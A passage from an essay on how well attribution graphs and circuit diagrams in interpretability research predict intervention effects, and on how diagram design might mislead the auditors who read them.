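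The choice of range can therefore change the result. In the acronym example, the "Analytics" features mostly affect "dag" through groups of features in layer 13 and later. Ameisen and colleagues expected the effect of suppressing "Analytics" to level off before the range reached layer 13 and to shrink as the range extended further, because the range would then fix the outputs of the layers that pass the change on.

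### Why a direct arrow nearly always passes

In the invented lunchbox circuit, removing "fruit" with attention fixed lowers the input of "apples" by 3.0. The software already calculated that 3.0 to draw the arrow, so the experiment mostly repeats the calculation. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that direct arrows are "nearly forced" to pass such tests, and that success is guaranteed when the intervention's range of layers ends at the layer where the target feature takes its input.

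Removing "fruit" switches off "apples", and the diagram predicts that the word "apple" will then become less likely. Checking this prediction is the informative test, because it holds only if the original model's later layers respond to the change as the transcoder's features would. They may not if the transcoder has learned a different mechanism or if another part of the model compensates. A caption that reports only that suppressing A reduced B may therefore add almost no information beyond the arrow from A to B. A report that C and the output also changed as predicted is much better evidence.

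These tests still leave the experimenter a lot of freedom. Ameisen and colleagues often had to set features to negative multiples of their original values to change the output noticeably, and they describe their choice of strength as somewhat ad hoc. For each group of features, they used the range of layers that suppressed the output most. Both choices make an effect easier to find. The experiments can show that a group of features pushes the output in the expected direction, but they are much weaker evidence that the arrow has the right size.

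### How well influence predicts effects

Tests of selected arrows can't show how often a typical arrow would pass. For a broader check, Ameisen and colleagues removed each feature in turn from the graphs for 20 prompts and measured how the downstream features changed. They compared each change with the graph's influence score for that pair of features. The average rank correlation was 0.72, where 1 means the graph ranked the effects perfectly and 0 means it ranked them no better than chance.

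This is a fairly strong result, and relatively few pairs had high influence but no effect. But some of the agreement comes from direct arrows, which the method almost guarantees will pass. The comparison also ignored signs, so it didn't test whether an arrow that should excite a feature does so. Because attention was fixed, it also couldn't detect effects on where the model attends.

Ameisen and colleagues also compared the two models as a whole by making the same change to the local replacement model and the original, then measuring how the residual stream shifted in each. One layer later, the two shifts had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. Their directions matched less well over the following layers. The size of the shift became inaccurate much faster, perhaps because the replacement model keeps the normalisation denominators fixed. Larger transcoders,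 which reproduce the original activations more accurately, did slightly worse on direction and considerably worse on size.

The graphs are therefore best at predicting effects within a few layers of a change. A diagram from prompt to output usually covers many more layers, and nothing in the drawing shows that its predictions become less reliable farther from the change.

Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2025), in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, explain why testing each step of a description separately isn't enough. Suppose a description has five steps, and each matches the network on 95% of inputs. In the worst case, each step fails on different inputs, so all five match on only 75%. With 20 such steps, there may be no input on which all of them match. Palumbo and colleagues therefore require that the steps match the network both one at a time and in combination, and that the output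 stays the same when parts of the network are replaced by the corresponding steps. They point out that a well-known analysis of a small network trained on modular addition lacked the combined tests.

Their standard applies to a description of a whole task, written as a program and tested on many inputs. A graph for one prompt isn't such a program. To apply the standard to the acronym diagram, a researcher would have to turn its caption into explicit rules, such as "find the first letter of each word", and then check each intermediate result on many acronyms.

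### A replication in an image model

*DifFRACT* repeats the comparison between influence and effect in FLUX.1[schnell], a text-to-image model. The researchers used 86 graphs, each tracing the causes of one feature. In each graph, they removed the 30 most influential features one at a time and measured the effect of each removal on the other 29, which gave 870 pairs per graph.

| Model and type of feature traced | Graphs | Mean rank correlation |
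|---|---|---|
| Ameisen and colleagues' language model | 20 | 0.72 |
| FLUX.1[schnell], image features | 51 | 0.68 |
| FLUX.1[schnell], text features | 35 | 0.55 |
| FLUX.1[dev], image features | 80 | 0.62 |
| SD3.5-medium, image features | 80 | 0.58 |

The lower scores in the image models may reflect a harder test rather than worse graphs. *DifFRACT* let the rest of the original model, including its attention, respond freely, which is a harder test than constrained patching. It also compared only the most influential features with one another, and features that are all important are harder to rank. However, its graphs came from case studies already chosen for presentation, so they aren't a random sample of what the method produces.

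Values for individual graphs ranged from 0.32 to 0.90 in FLUX.1[schnell]. Pairs with similar influence scores could differ in effect by a factor of ten or more, especially when the scores were low or moderate. A reader can be fairly confident that a very thick arrow matters more than a very thin one, but much less confident about which of two arrows of similar thickness matters more.

The same paper has good examples of predictions that could easily have failed. One graph for a "reflection" feature had a dominant source, and the researchers suppressed two other features that contributed only about 1% as much. All 85 images stayed the same, as expected if those two features didn't matter. Another graph contained a feature that responds to the word "dog" and suppresses cat features. Reversing this feature never turned a dog into a cat in 36 attempts, and suppressing the dog features did so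 only once. Doing both, at lower strength, produced a cat 13 times. Someone testing each cause alone would probably have concluded that neither could produce a cat.

The researchers also tested whether the graph helped them choose causes better than a simpler method did. FLUX tends to draw a stop sign red even if the prompt asks for a white one. They suppressed a "red" feature and three others, chosen either from the graph or because they tend to be active at the same time as "red". The object had the requested colour in 82.1% of images with the features from the graph and 76.7% with those from the simpler method, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. Suppressing the features from the graph ruined the object in fewer images, 13.8% against 21.7%. In FLUX.1[dev], where a vision-language model judged the images, the difference in colour was larger, at 81.9% against 62.7%. A successful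 intervention is therefore better evidence for the arrows when features chosen without them do clearly worse.

Results also depend on what the experimenter substitutes for the removed parts. Seth and colleagues cite earlier work in which changing the replacement, for example from zero to an average value, could reverse the ranking of methods for finding circuits. Their software therefore reports six kinds of check instead of a single score. An auditor who sees only "faithfulness: 90%" beside a diagram doesn't know which check produced the number or whether another would have given a different result.

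### Testing the reader

All these experiments test whether the graph is accurate, but a reader can still draw a false conclusion from an accurate graph. Researchers have mostly used language models to evaluate how readable attribution graphs are, as in the tests by Patel and colleagues and in *ADAG*. Patel and colleagues also generated 1,000 graphs from Wikipedia text and had a language model flag the interesting ones for people to review. In such a system, an auditor sees the graphs that the model selects, and nobody has tested whether the model interprets arrows as people do.

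The closest study of human readers, *CausalXRL* (2026), tested explanations of a program that plays a game. Participants saw a state of the game and answered multiple-choice questions about what would happen a few steps later. One group could inspect a causal graph for that state. The other saw SHAP values, which estimate how much each input contributed to the program's decision, and could also look back at earlier states. Because the groups differed in two ways, a difference in their scores wouldn't show the effect of the graph alone. Participants also rated how understandable and sufficient the explanations were and how much they trusted them. These ratings can't replace the prediction task, because people might also rate a tidy but wrong diagram highly.

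No published study appears to have varied the arrows or layout of a neural network circuit diagram and measured what readers then predict about the network. In a fairly simple experiment, researchers would draw a circuit they had already tested thoroughly in four ways, with arrows or plain lines, and with the boxes in a row or arranged by layer. The boxes, labels and links would be the same in all four. Each participant would see one version and predict how suppressing one box would affect particular other boxes and the output.

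*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) offers a good scoring method. Its main measure is how often people correctly predict an AI system's decision from an explanation over 20 trials. The decision is hidden so that they can't copy it. For circuits, researchers would get the correct answers by intervening in the original model. They would fix the intervention strength and the range of layers in advance, and let attention patterns change in response.

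The questions would have to include changes that have no effect. The circuit for 36 + 59 is a good choice because its routes for the rough size and the last digit are largely independent. Suppose that the drawing in a row puts the rough size before the last digit:

| Features suppressed | What readers predict | Result in the model | Likely answer from the row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last digit of one number | Last digit of the sum | Less active | Less active |
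| Last digit of one number | Rough size of the sum | Mostly unchanged | Unchanged |
| Rough size of one number | Last digit of the sum | Mostly unchanged | Less active |

Only the last question would reveal that readers had mistaken the row for a sequence. Every drawing would score well on a test made up of questions like the first, because suppressing a feature does affect the next one along its route.

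A fifth group should see the prompt and the labelled boxes without any links. Many people could guess without a diagram that suppressing "Texas" will make "Austin" less likely, so only a higher score than this group's would show that the links helped. Participants should also say how confident they are, since a confident wrong prediction is a bigger problem in an audit than an admitted guess.

A study comparing two drawings would need about 25 people per group to have a good chance of detecting a difference of 0.8 standard deviations, the size of the effect that arrows had on descriptions of brakes and pumps. Detecting half that difference would take about 100 per group. Few organisations employ that many interpretability specialists, so a realistic study would probably train students to read the diagrams and repeat the main comparison with a smaller group of auditors. It would also need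 several circuits, because one unusually clear or confusing example could determine the result.

### Changes to the drawing

Designers can improve their diagrams without waiting for this experiment, but most of the possible improvements are still guesses about what readers need.

The easiest correction is to add a legend, such as "Each arrow shows how much one group of features adds to another's input on this prompt, in a substitute model with fixed attention." This addresses the belief that an arrow shows a necessary or general cause. But a legend may not be enough, since many chemistry students still misread the arrows in orbital diagrams after using software that explained them.

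The legend should also name the model. *Risk and Refusal* (2026), a study of how language models respond to people who disclose suicidal thoughts, includes graphs of 20 responses from small open models. Seven of the responses came from Qwen2.5-1.5B, which had no transcoders, so the researchers traced them through a different model, Qwen3-1.7B. They explain this in an appendix, where they also write that the graphs are descriptive and do not show "causal mechanisms". A reader who saw one of these seven graphs without the appendix would have no reason to suspect either limitation.

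Another change is to draw what the diagram leaves out. A grey box labelled "not explained", with an arrow to each box it affects, would make it harder to mistake a partial diagram for a complete one, or a box without incoming arrows for the start of the computation. The full graphs in *DifFRACT* come close to this, because the researchers never prune error nodes. They keep the transcoder's errors separate from the contributions of features that the software had no time to trace. For image features, they report what makes up the input of the feature at the end of an average graph:

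| Source | Share of the input |
|---|---|
| Features in the graph | 46% |
| Error nodes | 30% |
| The model's input | 12% |
| Small contributions dropped during construction | 8% |
| Contributions removed by pruning | 4% |

For text features, the graph's features supplied 84%. A reader could not guess this difference from two equally neat diagrams, one of each kind. No one has tested whether a grey box helps, and readers might mistake it for a real component. The shares also combine positive and negative contributions, so a small grey box could hide two large contributions that cancel out.

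Showing the same graph at several levels of pruning would help with another mistake, taking the number of boxes for the number of steps in the model. If a chain stands alone at one threshold and has parallel features beside it at the next, the reader can see that the threshold setting produced the chain. Seth and colleagues' software already has a threshold slider and can show circuits side by side, but there is no evidence yet that people draw better conclusions with these tools. The boxes would probably have to stay in the same places between versions, or readers might attribute meaning to their movement.

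Diagrams could also distinguish arrows that researchers have tested from those that software has only calculated. Ameisen and colleagues already do some of this. They print the results of interventions on their simplified diagrams and outline in orange the boxes they expect to change. But simply marking an arrow "tested" would be misleading, because a direct arrow passes the test almost automatically. It would be better to mark whole paths, from the suppressed box through at least one other box to the output, and to show failed predictions as well as successful ones.

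Auditors might learn more if they could make the interventions themselves. The best evidence comes from a different kind of model, which identifies concepts a person can recognise and then uses them to make a decision. *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025) reports that experts who couldn't change the concepts agreed with the model's predictions 81% of the time, although the model was right only about 70% of the time. Experts who could change them agreed with its initial predictions 66% of the time and were more accurate. Among lay people, making changes increased agreement with the model, and accuracy improved only for those given an inaccurate model. Interactive diagrams may therefore lead other people to trust a model too much, even if they make experts more critical.

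A table beside the graph would remove the effects of position. For the lunchbox circuit, assume that "juicy" supplies the half of the input to "say a food" that doesn't come from "fruit". The shares are then:

| From | To "apples" | To "say a food" | To the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Fruit" | 0.46 | 0.50 | None |
| "Juicy" | 0.31 | 0.50 | None |
| "Citrus" | −0.23 | None | None |
| "Apples" | | None | 0.70 |
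| "Say a food" | None | | 0.30 |

The table shows that "apples" doesn't affect "say a food", although their boxes would be next to each other if the diagram were laid out in a row. It also shows that "citrus" works against "apples". A route of several links is harder to follow in the table than in a graph, because the reader has to go back and forth between rows and columns.

Research on other kinds of diagram has found the same trade-off. In *Diagrammatic Reasoning*, Bechtel describes an experiment with a game in which players pick numbers from 1 to 9 and try to be the first to have three that add up to 15. The game is the same as noughts and crosses if the numbers are written in the right places on the board. People took much longer to find a good strategy when they played with numbers, because on the board they could look for lines. Bechtel also notes that scientists often draw the same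 data in several formats because each reveals different patterns, which is a reason to print both the table and the graph, side by side.

### Diagrams as working hypotheses

One good defence of simplified circuit diagrams is that scientists in many fields draw mechanisms before they fully understand them. Bechtel describes how researchers who study the body's daily rhythms use diagrams to work out how a mechanism could produce what they observe, in part by imagining its parts in motion. On this view, the diagram is meant to be read functionally. Researchers use that reading to predict what should happen, then run experiments to find where the drawing is wrong.

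A drawing on paper can make it easier to change one's mind. In another experiment that Bechtel describes, people were shown a picture that looks like either a duck or a rabbit, but so briefly that they noticed only one. None of them could find the other animal in their mental image, even with hints. When they drew the picture from memory and looked at the drawing, they all found it.

Interpretability researchers treat their graphs as hypotheses. Ameisen and colleagues describe their published examples as "simplified stories" of even the limited understanding that the graphs contain. They also revised some of their own interpretations. For example, they first concluded from ordinary text that a feature for "6 + 9" represented any sum ending in 5, then corrected this after examining its activity on sums directly. The *DifFRACT* researchers built about 150 graphs and kept those that suggested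 a testable hypothesis, whether or not the later intervention succeeded. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) warns that visualisations risk overgeneralisation and that claims based on them need further experiments.

But the defence works only if someone can revise the diagram. The researcher who drew it can return to the full graph, try another grouping or run the model again. An auditor who receives only the final figure can do none of this, and may not know which alternatives the researcher rejected.

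A printed circuit diagram may also be further from the evidence than it looks. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) bases its printed figures on "a reduced, readable summary" of the most salient paths, which Claude helped produce from the traced graph and its automatically generated labels. The paper also provides interactive versions to make the underlying circuits easier to audit. An auditor who looks only at the printed figures is relying on a selection that a language model helped make.

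Whether the defence covers an auditor therefore depends on how the auditor uses the figure. An auditor can reasonably use an untested diagram to decide what to investigate next, since a wrong guess wastes only some time, but not to close an investigation, for example by concluding that a model did not intend to deceive because the figure shows a harmless route to its answer. Calling the diagram a hypothesis in the caption doesn't make it less likely that a harmful route is missing.

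An auditor who can't run the model could still rely on a figure for a narrower conclusion if it came with the results of suitable tests. To judge whether one route is enough to explain an answer, the auditor would need to know what happened when researchers suppressed that route and the known alternatives, separately and together, and how much of the output remained unexplained. Without those results, the auditor has to trust the judgement of whoever drew the figure, and in a company's own safety report that person usually works for the company that built the model.
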